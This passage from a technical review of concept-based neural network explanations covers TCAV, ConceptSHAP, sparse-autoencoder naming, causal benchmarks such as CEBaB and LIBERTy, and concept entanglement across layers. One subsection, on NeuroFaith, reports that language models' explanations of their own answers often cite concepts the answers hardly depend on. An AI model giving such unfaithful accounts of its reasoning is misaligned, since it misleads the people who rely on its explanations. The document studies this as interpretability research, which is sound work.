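where η is completeness and the sum covers every set S of the other concepts.

Suppose completeness is 0.5 for stripes alone, 0.4 for grass alone and 0.8 for both. Stripes contribute 0.5 if we add them first and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 if we add them after grass, which averages 0.45. Grass contributes 0.4 if we add it first and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 if we add it after stripes, which averages 0.35. The two averages add up to 0.8, and the information that the concepts have in common is split equally between them.

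The number of sets doubles with each added concept. Yeh and colleagues used 53 concepts in one experiment, which gives about nine quadrillion sets. For long lists of concepts, an analyst therefore has to estimate the shares from a sample.

They also developed a method that searches for concept vectors with high completeness. It rewards vectors that lie close to real patches of images or text, and penalises vectors that resemble each other. For a classifier of film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. One consisted of harsh phrases such as "wasting my time", and another of milder negative ones. Adding five harsh phrases to each review lowered the average score from 0.52 to 0.10, while adding five mild ones lowered it only to 0.36. Yet the mild concept had the larger ConceptSHAP share, 0.31 against 0.28. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with weakly negative reviews,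 which the harsh concept misses. A ConceptSHAP share measures how much a concept adds to accuracy, which can differ from how strongly it moves the output.

### Naming the concepts and testing the names

A cluster or direction comes without a name, and people often agree on which examples belong together but not on what to call them. In Ghorbani and colleagues' study, 30 people correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. But when they were asked to describe a concept in one word, only 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The difference matters because a network that detects faces may miss a person seen from behind.

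Researchers usually name a direction from the examples that activate it most strongly, which can make a poor name look right. Suppose a direction responds only to Dalmatians and we call it "dog". All its strongest examples are dogs, but it doesn't respond to other breeds. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brought 19 ways of testing such names into one framework. Many common tests, including those that use only strongly activating inputs, failed basic sanity checks. A fair test also needs inputs that fit the name but may not activate the direction.

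Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested descriptions of directions from sparse autoencoders on new images. For each of 1,000 directions, they chose five pairs of images that were similar overall but differed sharply in how strongly they activated the direction. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model that can interpret images, used the description to predict which image in each pair had the higher activation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows its accuracy for directions from two vision networks.

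| What the model saw | Birds and cars | Everyday images |
|---|---|---|
| A written description | 59–63% | 71–74% |
| The strongest examples | 61–67% | 72–75% |
| The strongest and weakest examples | 68–73% | 74–77% |
| Both, plus edited images | 69–75% | 74–76% |

The same model had written the descriptions from the strongest examples, so putting those examples into words lost some information. Adding the weakest examples helped more than any other change. The edited images show how a picture changes when the direction's activation is raised or lowered, which can separate two properties that always occur together, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. The edited images helped consistently for birds and cars but not for everyday images. The pairs were deliberately difficult, but a written description that is right 60% of the time is a weak basis for an explanation.

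Names can also fail in language models. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied an autoencoder with a million directions for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For each direction they tested, they took 15 texts that activated it, had another model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 directions that seemed easy to interpret, 82 were activated by at most half of the new texts, and 23 by at most a fifth.

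That is only 6%, but the researchers had already excluded 79% of the directions they sampled, because some were too rare and others did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. The share among all directions may therefore be higher. To check whether the failures came from flaws in the new texts, the researchers mixed texts that had failed to activate a direction with real examples and asked people to judge them. People rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

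The problem was worse in larger dictionaries. One known cause is that a general direction stops activating on inputs that a more specific direction covers. For example, a direction for mathematics may not activate on algebra if the dictionary also has a direction for algebra. An analyst who used the mathematics direction to measure the effect of "mathematics" would then miss the part due to algebra.

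*ConEx* starts with concept names, so they don't have to be guessed later. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model searches the images for them. The method keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of a class's images and cover enough of the object, then computes a concept vector for each from its segments. For a dataset of a thousand classes, this left 3,602 concepts.

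In a study, 58 people saw images with one concept highlighted and chose the matching set of examples from five. They chose correctly 72% of the time for *ConEx*, 58% for ACE and 34% for a third method, MCD. But *ConEx* can only find concepts that the language model generates and the segmentation model can detect. Because it favours attributes that cover the object, it may also exclude backgrounds, which are often what an analyst most needs to know about.

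### Choosing between found and user-defined concepts

| | User-defined concepts | Found concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only what is on the list | Whatever the directions can reconstruct, including surprises |
| Meaning | The name is fixed, but the vector may represent something else | The direction fits the activations, but the name is a guess |
| Stability | Depends on the examples | Depends on the method and often on the random starting point |
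| Cost | Examples or descriptions for each concept, then little computation | No labels, but often long training, then naming and testing |

In vision networks, neither approach is reliably stable. When Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for the same concept from two datasets, the vectors agreed even less than the directions from two runs of a TopK autoencoder, although the autoencoder had the advantage that both runs used the same data. The approaches also require very different amounts of computation. FastCAV computes a vector in less than a second, while the autoencoders for DINOv2 were trained on more than 250 million image patches, with 50 passes through the data.

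For language models, the evidence comes from separate studies of each approach. Scherbakov and colleagues used 1,036 user-defined concepts, far fewer than the million directions that Tian and colleagues sampled from. But the vectors for the user-defined concepts were almost perfectly reproducible when computed from enough generated stories. Language models can now write such examples easily, which removes much of the work of defining a concept in advance. A large dictionary is still more likely to contain a concept that nobody would have thought to define.

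If the analyst already knows which concept to test, such as whether a loan model uses gender, a user-defined vector is the natural choice. Searching thousands of directions for one that seems to represent "gender" adds work and another source of error. Discovery is more useful when a network makes mistakes that nobody can explain. The analyst can then check a promising discovery by collecting new inputs with and without the suspected property, computing a user-defined vector from them, and seeing whether it leads to the same conclusion as the discovered direction.

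## Checking explanations against what the model does

A discovered direction and a user-defined vector can lead to the same wrong conclusion about the network. For example, both might represent pastures when they are meant to represent horses. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it identifies what the model's output depends on. To test this, we have to change a concept and check whether the output responds as the explanation predicts. The easiest tests change the activations. Stronger tests change the input, so they don't rely on a concept vector being right.

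### Deleting and inserting concepts

A deletion test removes concepts from the activations, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with all concepts removed and adds them back in the same order, so the output should rise quickly.

Deletion and insertion tests can disagree about the same concept. Suppose a network gives a zebra logit of 10 if a layer detects stripes or an upright mane, and 0 otherwise. For a photograph that shows both, deleting the stripes leaves the logit at 10, while inserting stripes alone raises it from 0 to 10. Stripes are sufficient for the high logit but not necessary. If the logit were 10 only when both features were present, deleting the stripes would lower it to 0, and inserting them alone would leave it at 0.

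Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) use deletion in *NeuroFaith* to check the explanations that language models give for their own answers. A model classifies a text and then explains its answer, and a second model lists the concepts in the explanation. For each concept, the researchers compute a difference-of-means vector from texts with and without it. They subtract λ times this vector from the activations at the last token, varying λ between 0 and 1, and fit a straight line to the probability of the original answer as λ changes. They use the slope as the concept's importance, or zero if the slope isn't statistically significant. An explanation's score is the share of its concepts that matter by this measure.

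On news articles that the models classified correctly, the average score was 55% for Gemma-2-2B, 96% for Gemma-2-9B and 74% for Gemma-2-27B. On legal texts, all three scored between 53% and 59%. Many of these explanations therefore named concepts that the answer hardly depended on, at least along the vectors the researchers used.

For two-step questions, Bhan and colleagues used a weaker test, checking only whether a concept was present. For example, to name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model would normally have to work out that the director is Ingmar Bergman. Among correct answers, the name given in the explanation appeared in the relevant activations only 48 to 69% of the time. The models may have reached the other answers by a shortcut, but the decoding method may also have missed some names.

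Deletions and insertions, like large finite steps, can produce activations unlike any that the network normally computes. In the earlier example, the one-unit step along "striped" moved image B from (2, 0) to about (2.95, −0.32). Many layers set negative values to zero, and no image could produce this point in such a layer. Similarly, Bhan and colleagues limit λ to 1 because a stronger edit can make a language model break down.

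A drop in the output after deleting a concept's direction may mean only that the edit damaged the activations. It helps to remove random directions by the same amount and compare the results. Another option is to replace the activations with those of a real input that lacks the concept, although such an input will usually differ in other ways too.

Even a realistic edit tests only whether the network uses the vector, not whether the vector represents the concept it is named after. If the "horse" vector mostly represents pastures and the network uses pastures to recognise horses, deleting the vector will lower the "horse" logit, and the explanation will pass the test even though the vector is mislabelled.

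### Networks trained on captioned images

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they knew roughly the right answer. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the data, the caption always named the class. In the others, they replaced some captions with random words. At a noise level of 30%, for example, each photograph of a cab had a 30% chance of carrying a word such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both.

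The researchers measured each network's accuracy on images without captions to estimate what it had learned. A network that relied on the captions should do badly on these images. The researchers then computed TCAV scores for an image concept and a caption concept for each class. The examples for the image concept were photographs of the class, and those for the caption concept were captioned images with every pixel outside the caption shuffled.

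The TCAV scores for the image concept followed the networks' accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, accuracy was high at every level of caption noise, and so was the score. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. People who saw saliency maps for the same networks were about equally likely to be very confident whether they chose the right concept or the wrong one.

This is good evidence that TCAV can work, but the ground truth is only approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify the picture alone, but not that it relies on the picture when there is also a caption. It might follow the caption whenever there is one and use the picture only when there isn't. Putting the word "cucumber" on a photograph of a cab would reveal this, because the caption and the picture would indicate different classes. The test is also an easy one because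 the captions look quite unlike the objects, whereas an analyst often wants to separate concepts that are hard to tell apart, such as gender and hair length.

### Why association is not enough

Suppose a model ignores stripes and gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 for every image that shows savanna and 0.1 for every other image. Painting out the stripes and leaving the savanna alone wouldn't change the output. But if 90% of the striped test images and 10% of the unstriped ones show savanna, the average output is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for striped images and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for unstriped ones. This difference of 0.64 makes the model seem to rely heavily on stripes, though it comes entirely from the savanna.

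Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a measure that avoids this mistake. The causal concept effect of a concept C on the output f is

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

where E stands for the average. The expression do(C = 1) means that we make the concept present and hold fixed everything that it doesn't cause, which is different from selecting images that already show it. In the example, the causal concept effect is 0 for stripes and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for savanna.

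The probe dataset can introduce the same error into concept vectors. Suppose a layer's first activation, a₁, is 1 for images with savanna and 0 otherwise, and its second is 1 for images with stripes and 0 otherwise. The model's output is then 0.1 + 0.8a₁. If we use the test images as the probe dataset, the activations average (0.9, 1) for striped images and (0.1, 0) for unstriped ones, and the difference gives the concept vector (0.8, 1). The output's sensitivity along this vector, scaled to length 1, is about 0.5 for every image, so stripes get a TCAV score of 1. If half the images in each group showed savanna, the vector would be (0, 1) and the sensitivity would be 0.

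Goyal and colleagues showed a similar failure in a trained network. Like Schrouff and colleagues, they used red and green bars, and they trained the network to recognise the bars' orientation. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars but only 10% of the vertical ones were red. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour, so switching a bar from red to green did not change its prediction. The causal effect of colour was therefore zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0. When they balanced the colours, TCAV also gave colour no importance.

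They think that the association between colour and class probably misled TCAV. The score's indifference to size may also have contributed.

Recolouring a drawn bar is easy, but replacing a male doctor in a photograph with a female doctor in the same clothes and position is much harder. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained an image generator to produce pairs of images that differ only in the chosen concept. Such a generator can itself learn associations between concepts. When used to add a bicycle, for example, it might also add a car because the two often appear together.

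The measured causal effect of a concept also depends on whether the things it influences are changed along with it. If gender influences a job applicant's work experience, the total effect of gender on the prediction includes the effect of the resulting change in experience. Changing only "he" to "she" in the application measures the direct effect. Either effect may be of interest, but an explanation can be right about only one of them.

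### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Text is easier to edit than photographs. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built the *CEBaB* dataset by asking people to rewrite 2,299 real restaurant reviews, changing one aspect of the visit and keeping the rest the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or missing from the review. In a simplified example, a diner praises the lobster and the decor but complains about the waiter. If an editor changes the praise for the lobster to criticism, the overall rating drops from four stars to two. Five people checked each edit, and five rated each text. The full dataset contains 15,089 texts.

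For each pair of reviews, the causal effect for that single input is the model's output for the edited text minus its output for the original. To score an explanation method, the researchers measure the distance between this effect and the one the method predicts, and average it over all pairs.

In a comparison of several methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, most could not beat a simple baseline. To estimate how editing a review would change the model's output, the baseline finds another real review with the aspects that the edited one should have, and subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for the one it found. It needs no access to the model's activations.

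A difference in scale is unlikely to fully explain TCAV's poor result, even though a TCAV sensitivity is a slope and not a change in probability. Abraham and colleagues used three distance measures that treat the direction and size of an effect differently, and the results largely agreed. The TCAV vectors also had no protection against correlated aspects, such as good food and good service in the same review.

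### Texts generated from a known causal model

People who edit a review have to decide for themselves what else should change. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating the texts from a causal model specified in advance. The causal model's equations calculate each concept's value from the concepts that influence it and random noise. GPT-4o then turns the values into a text, following a template and adding a few facts about an invented person.

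In one of the three datasets, for example, a nurse's years of experience depend on age. Both have three levels, numbered from 0 to 2, and the equation rounds 0.8 × age + noise to the nearest level. A nurse in the middle age group with a noise value of 0.1 gets 0.9, which rounds to 1, or 10 to 19 years of experience. The counterfactual in which this nurse is older keeps the same noise but changes the age to 2. This gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, or 20 to 25 years. GPT-4o then writes a new text from the updated values, with the same template and personal facts. Gender and race stay the same because age doesn't influence them.

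The datasets, which together contain about 3,200 pairs of texts, cover three tasks:

- predicting from an interview whether a nurse will experience workplace violence
- telling migraine, sinusitis and influenza apart from a description of symptoms
- judging job applicants from their personal statements.

Toker and colleagues applied eight explanation methods to the predictions of five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and prompted Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o without fine-tuning. One method uses a language model to rewrite the text with the concept changed. Five are matching methods, which search a collection for similar texts that have the desired value of the concept. Linear erasure removes from the activations everything about a concept that a linear classifier could detect. ConceptSHAP divides credit for the model's accuracy among TCAV vectors.

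The researchers report two measures. The error is the average of three distances between the true and predicted effects, so 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly predicts which of two changes has the larger effect on each class, and 1 is perfect. Suppose that more work experience changes an applicant's probabilities of being rated weak, good or outstanding by −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, while volunteering changes them by −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The differences between the two effects are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If a method's predicted effects differ by −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, the signs agree for two of the three classes, so the order-faithfulness is 2/3.

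The table shows the average results for explanations of single predictions.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a network not tuned to the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
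| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear erasure | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The researchers ran linear erasure only on the symptom descriptions and the three fine-tuned models, so its figures cannot be compared directly with those for the other methods. But on the same texts and models, the best matching method averaged an error of 0.29 and an order-faithfulness of 0.79, which makes the gap between the two methods slightly wider.

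The winning method finds similar texts using a DeBERTa network fine-tuned on the same task, which gives it an advantage when the model being explained is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. Its error was 0.16 for that model but 0.48 for GPT-4o. An analyst explaining a large commercial model should expect an error closer to 0.48.

ConceptSHAP was tested only as a global method, by checking how many pairs of concepts it put in the right order. It got 44% right for the nurses, 33% for the symptoms and 45% for the job applicants, while a random order would get half right on average. The best matching method scored between 78% and 88%.

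They also published the top three concepts according to four of the methods, for one model on each dataset. Every method missed at least one of the true top three somewhere in these examples. For Qwen-2.5 on the nurse data, gender, department and age had the largest effects, but ConceptSHAP listed gender, race and seniority. The best-matching method found all three for the symptom data but missed one in each of the other two examples.

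ConceptSHAP may still measure contributions to accuracy correctly, but the result shows that we shouldn't read its ranking as a list of the concepts with the largest effects.

### How far the benchmark results carry over

In earlier work on CEBaB, asking a language model to rewrite the review gave better explanations than matching, whereas on LIBERTy matching did better. Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models both make the smallest edit that changes the concept, so a method can score well on CEBaB partly by imitating human editors. But LIBERTy may give matching a similar advantage, because the texts in the collection come from the same generator as the counterfactuals. The rewriting model also had to infer how a change in one concept would affect the others, because it had no access to the equations.

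Thirteen people checked a sample of the synthetic texts and found that the texts expressed 94% of the intended concept values on average, but only 85% in the personal statements. If a text doesn't express an intended change, the model can't respond to it, and the measured effect will be too small. Writing a new text can also change incidental wording, so part of a measured effect may be a response to that wording. The settings used for GPT-4o make it give the same text each time for the same instructions, but they don't limit its changes to the relevant sentences.

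The simplification of the causal models matters less because, as Toker and colleagues point out, the benchmark tests whether an explanation describes the model correctly, not whether the model's picture of nurses is accurate. This is a reason to accept the scores within the benchmark, but a method that does well on these texts could still do badly on real medical notes or job applications, where concepts are stated less clearly and nobody has a complete list of them.

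The models are also old. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 date from 2024, and the other two are older. Gemini 1.5 Pro, also from 2024, did the rewriting. A current model would probably follow the instructions better, but it would still have no access to the equations, so some of the problem would remain.

Llama-3.1, one of the prompted models, is a poor test case for a different reason. For each concept in the nurse task, the researchers added up the changes in probability over all the classes, and every total was between 0.21 and 0.23. Effects this similar are hard to rank, and no method had an order-faithfulness above 0.56. The researchers suggest that the companies' later training made the prompted models less sensitive to race, gender and age. That doesn't fit Llama-3.1 well, since it was just as insensitive to a nurse's department. And GPT-4o responded more strongly to race on this task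 (0.72) than the causal model's equations did (0.48).

### Why faithfulness criteria disagree

Even with a reliable way to change features and measure the output, there is more than one way to score an explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common criteria can each prefer a different explanation of the same prediction. In their example, an input has four features and the model's score is 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation assigns the features four importance values, and the criteria judge them as follows:

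- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the importance values and the actual drops. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the drop in the score when we keep only the two features that the explanation ranks highest. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when we remove those two features. Higher is better.

| Importance values | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
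|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it ranks last on sufficiency because its top two features alone give a score of only 1. Features 3 and 4 look unimportant because removing either one lowers the score by at most 2, but removing both lowers it by 19. Each can largely make up for the loss of the other, as with the stripes and the mane.

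Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because the criteria test different claims, not because of measurement errors. "These features matter" could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. The right criterion therefore depends on what people will use the explanation for. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit. The notice has to state the main reasons accurately, but the rules don't prescribe a single method for selecting them, so the lender's choice of method needs its own justification.

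Their paper covers explanations in terms of input features, but the same argument applies to concepts. For instance, the fair test of concept sensitivity is to take a small step along the concept vector, not to delete the concept completely. But many people will take a high TCAV score to mean that the model relies on the concept. Anyone who presents the score that way should also test the effect of deleting the concept, preferably from the inputs.

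### An audit of concepts in retinal images

Different criteria also gave different results in a recent audit of medical concepts. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) examined two systems that report lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in photographs of the retina. MedSAM outlines the structures in the image, while Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text, answers fixed questions about them. The audit used 40 images, ten from each of four public datasets.

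The researchers divided each image into about seven regions, made 50 versions with different regions blacked out, and recorded how each system's concept scores changed. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between how much of the relevant evidence they had blacked out and how much the score changed. For Qwen2.5-VL, this correlation was 0.58 to 0.71 for blood vessels, depending on the dataset, but only 0.18 to 0.45 for lesions. For MedSAM, it was higher for lesions, at 0.41 to 0.62, than for vessels, at 0.13 to 0.50.

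Only seven of the 24 combinations of system, dataset and concept were significant at the 0.05 level, and a Bonferroni correction for 24 tests would leave three. The high correlation for vessels may partly reflect how much of the image was blacked out, since vessels run across most of the retina and blacking out almost any region hides some of them.

The researchers fitted a separate model to predict the change in each concept score from the pattern of black regions. It explained 85% of the variation for MedSAM and 51% for Qwen2.5-VL, so MedSAM's changes were easier to predict even though its vessel scores were less faithful.

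The researchers also added a date or a hospital logo to the images and measured how much the new explanations overlapped with the originals, with 1 meaning identical. With a date, MedSAM's overlap for the optic disc was at least 0.96 in every dataset. With a logo, it was at least 0.91 in three datasets but only 0.45 in the fourth. For vessels, the logo reduced MedSAM's overlap to between 0.25 and 0.43. Qwen2.5-VL's explanations with a date were very stable for lesions but much less stable for the optic disc.

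Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that black patches don't look like anything a doctor would see in a real retina, and that their results don't prove causation. The audit also covers only the concept scores. It tests whether a system's report of a lesion changes with the evidence in the image, but not whether a diagnosis would depend on that report, because neither system made a diagnosis. That dependence is easier to check in models that are faithful by design, because they compute their answer from the concepts themselves.

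## Recognising a misleading concept explanation

A concept vector can pass a significance test and still lead to the wrong conclusion, because some errors recur in every run, such as those caused by a background that all the positive examples share. These errors are hard to notice in a network trained on photographs, because nobody knows the correct explanation.

Nicolson and colleagues therefore created Elements, a dataset of artificial images, for *Explaining Explainability*. Each image shows four objects at random positions. In the standard version, an object has one of six colours, five shapes and three textures (solid, spotted or striped). The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles", and an image belongs to every class that matches at least one of its objects. A striped square next to a plain triangle doesn't count as a striped triangle, so the network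 has to learn which properties belong to the same object.

A small network with six convolutional layers reached 99.98% accuracy on new images. To do so well, it must have learned to use the properties that define the classes, so we know which concepts should score high. Generating an image takes only 0.004 seconds, which makes it easy to create versions of the dataset with a planted flaw.

### When a vector represents two concepts

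To study entanglement, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements with only three colours. In the first, every combination of properties was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also be blue or green. In the third, all red objects were triangles and all triangles were red.

The "red" and "triangle" vectors had no positive similarity in the first version and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two "red" vectors computed with different random images.

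Colour is irrelevant to the class "striped triangles". With the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers, as they should. With the second version, "red" also scored high.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations, the share of objects that are triangles and the share that are red. In the second version, random images might average (0.4, 0.2) if 40% of the objects are triangles and half of those are red. The positive examples for "red" contain only red objects, which in this version are all triangles, so they average (1, 1). The difference between the two averages is the vector (0.6, 0.8). If the class logit equals the first activation, its sensitivity along this vector is 0.6 for every image, so "red" gets a TCAV score of 1.

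The network may add to the problem. Its training data contained no red squares, so representing "red" separately from "triangle" would have done little to improve its predictions during training.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red to recognise striped triangles. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of these correctly. If it needed red, it should have missed the images in which the striped triangles were all blue or green.

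This shows that red isn't necessary, but red could still affect the logit. Suppose a striped triangle adds 10 to the logit, a red object adds 1, and the network outputs "yes" when the logit is above 5. This network would classify all 2,374 images correctly, and a positive sensitivity to red would be accurate. A more direct test would be to recolour a blue striped triangle red and see whether the logit changes. In the third version, even this test would be hard to interpret, because the training data contains no blue triangles.

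Concepts that exclude each other can also affect each other's vectors. In Elements, the vectors for different colours often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the vector for "red" also represented "not blue and not green". "Red" might then get a positive score because blue lowers the logit. The effect was weaker with six colours than with three, so it may be small in photographs, where concepts rarely form such neat groups.

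### Finding and separating entangled concepts

A good first check is a table of cosines between all the concept vectors. For a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, Nicolson and colleagues found that the vectors most similar to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". The similarity to "hedge" makes sense because many of the example hedges stood beside a path or road. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found similar groups in a collection of celebrity portraits, where the vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" were close together.

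A high cosine doesn't show whether one vector responds to the other concept's images. We can test this by projecting images of triangles onto the "red" vector and comparing their scores with those of random images. In the first version of Elements, the triangles scored about the same as the random images, but in the other two they scored higher.

The best remedy is usually to choose examples that differ only in the concept. In the two-activation example, comparing red triangles with blue and green ones gives (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), and the sensitivity along this vector is 0. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly recommends taking all the examples from one class when testing for confounders, which are misleading cues that tend to occur with a class. The confounder's vector is then less likely to include the real features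 of that class.

When such examples aren't available, we can adjust the vectors instead. Erogullari and colleagues fit all the vectors together and add the following penalty:

α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is a concept vector of length 1, so CCᵀ is the table of cosines between these vectors. I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when all the vectors are at right angles to each other.

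On the portraits, this made the vectors almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average they detected their concepts only slightly less well. Detection worsened most for "young" and improved for "pale skin". The researchers also added the "necktie" vector to the activations of an image generator. In their examples, the original vector gave people moustaches and glasses as well as neckties, while the adjusted one mostly added the necktie.

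But perpendicular vectors can be wrong too. In the two-activation example, images of triangles average (1, 0.5), so the "triangle" vector is (0.6, 0.3). If we remove the part of "red" that lies along it, the remainder points along (−1, 2). The logit falls in that direction, so red would seem to count against triangles. Turning both vectors away from each other by the same angle until they are perpendicular works better, and gives about (0.09, 0.996) for "red". The sensitivity is only 0.09, but it's positive for every image, so the TCAV score is still 1.

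A concept's score can also be misleading when the concept is correlated with the class. *ICON decomposition* tested this on a skin-cancer classifier by adding the outline of a microscope lens to some test images. The network had never seen the lens in training, so it couldn't have learned to rely on it. As the researchers raised the lens's correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94, the linear probe's score for the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. Scores based on concept vectors also stayed high.

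Their own method analyses all the concepts and the class together. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains, and credits any shared variation to the strongest contributor. It credited the lens with less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers. The rule for shared variation reduces false alarms, but it could credit the wrong concept if two almost always occur together, so the result still needs a follow-up test.

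In one such test, the method had identified sex as the main concept in a network that predicts binge drinking from brain scans. A linear probe also pointed to body mass index and other health-related concepts. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. This suggests that most of the original network's accuracy above chance had come from the link between sex and drinking.

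### When layers disagree

A concept vector in one layer generally has no exact counterpart in the next. Because the calculation between layers is not linear, there is generally no single vector that, when added to the next layer's activations, has the same effect on the rest of the network as adding the original vector for every input.

Many layers, for instance, set negative numbers to zero. If we add 1 to a number before this step, the effect on the output depends on the starting number. Going from 2 to 3 raises the output by 1, while going from −3 to −2 leaves it at 0. No fixed step in the next layer can match both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a vector in one layer has an exact counterpart in the next for all inputs only if the calculation between them is linear, apart from a pattern that repeats exactly with each step along the vector. A trained network is very unlikely to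 meet this condition.

For a single image, a very small step usually has an exact counterpart, which we can find by tracing the step forward through the network. But this counterpart differs between images, while a concept vector is the same for all of them.

In practice, vectors for the same concept are related but not equivalent across layers. Nicolson and colleagues compared the effect of a small step along the "striped" vector in one layer of ResNet-50 with the effect of a step along its counterpart in a later layer. The effects were more alike than for random vectors, but even a later vector optimised to match the earlier one did not match it fully. Vectors from different layers may represent different aspects of a concept. When the researchers generated images to match the "car" vectors, the images for earlier layers showed box-like shapes, while those for later layers showed recognisable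 parts of cars.

Concept directions also change between layers in language models. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) studied 17 concepts in 29 models. Within each model, activation vectors have the same number of entries at every layer, so vectors from different layers can be compared directly. Henry divided each model's layers into ranges, each around a point where the concept was especially easy to detect. The average cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of the main range was only 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation noise alone would have given a cosine of about 0.97. It's therefore risky to find a vector at one layer and use it at another.

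TCAV scores for the same concept may contradict each other across layers. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the score for "cross" suggested a positive influence in the fourth layer and a negative one in the fifth, although the classifiers could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. In ResNet-50, stripes seemed to make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely at a late layer, while the scores at earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. The "striped" classifiers were over 96% accurate at all of these layers, so we can't use accuracy to decide which result to believe.

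To measure how common such disagreements are, Nicolson and colleagues define a consistency score:

consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|

Here p is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is above the average score for random vectors. With eight layers, consistency is 1 if all eight scores are on the same side of the random average, 0.5 if six are, and 0 if they split evenly.

| | Elements | ResNet-50 |
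|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Share at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |

These means imply that a randomly chosen layer would differ in direction from the majority about 8% of the time for Elements and 7% for ResNet-50. An analyst who tests only one layer can't tell whether its result is one of these exceptions.

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the vectors from all layers into one, then translating it back for each layer. For "dotted" and "zebra" in GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, this reduced the standard deviation of the TCAV score across layers from 0.218 to 0.019. However, training penalises differences between layers, so smaller differences are no evidence that the explanation is right. In another network, MobileNetV2, the combined vectors gave "zigzagged" an average score of 0.63 for "zebra",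 slightly above the 0.60 for "striped".

A better way to judge a layer is to test the concept on classes where the answer is obvious. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this with "dog" in ResNet-50, whose thousand classes include 117 dog breeds. Moving towards "dog" raised the predictions for these breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. But several late layers showed no clear increase for the breeds. An analyst would have good reason to distrust the "dog" vectors from those layers, even if they classified photographs accurately.

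### Concepts tied to a position

A vector may represent "stripes on the left" when the analyst only meant "stripes". The standard vector for a 7 by 7 grid has separate entries for each position, so if the stripes in the positive examples are always on the left, the vector will mostly use the entries for that side.

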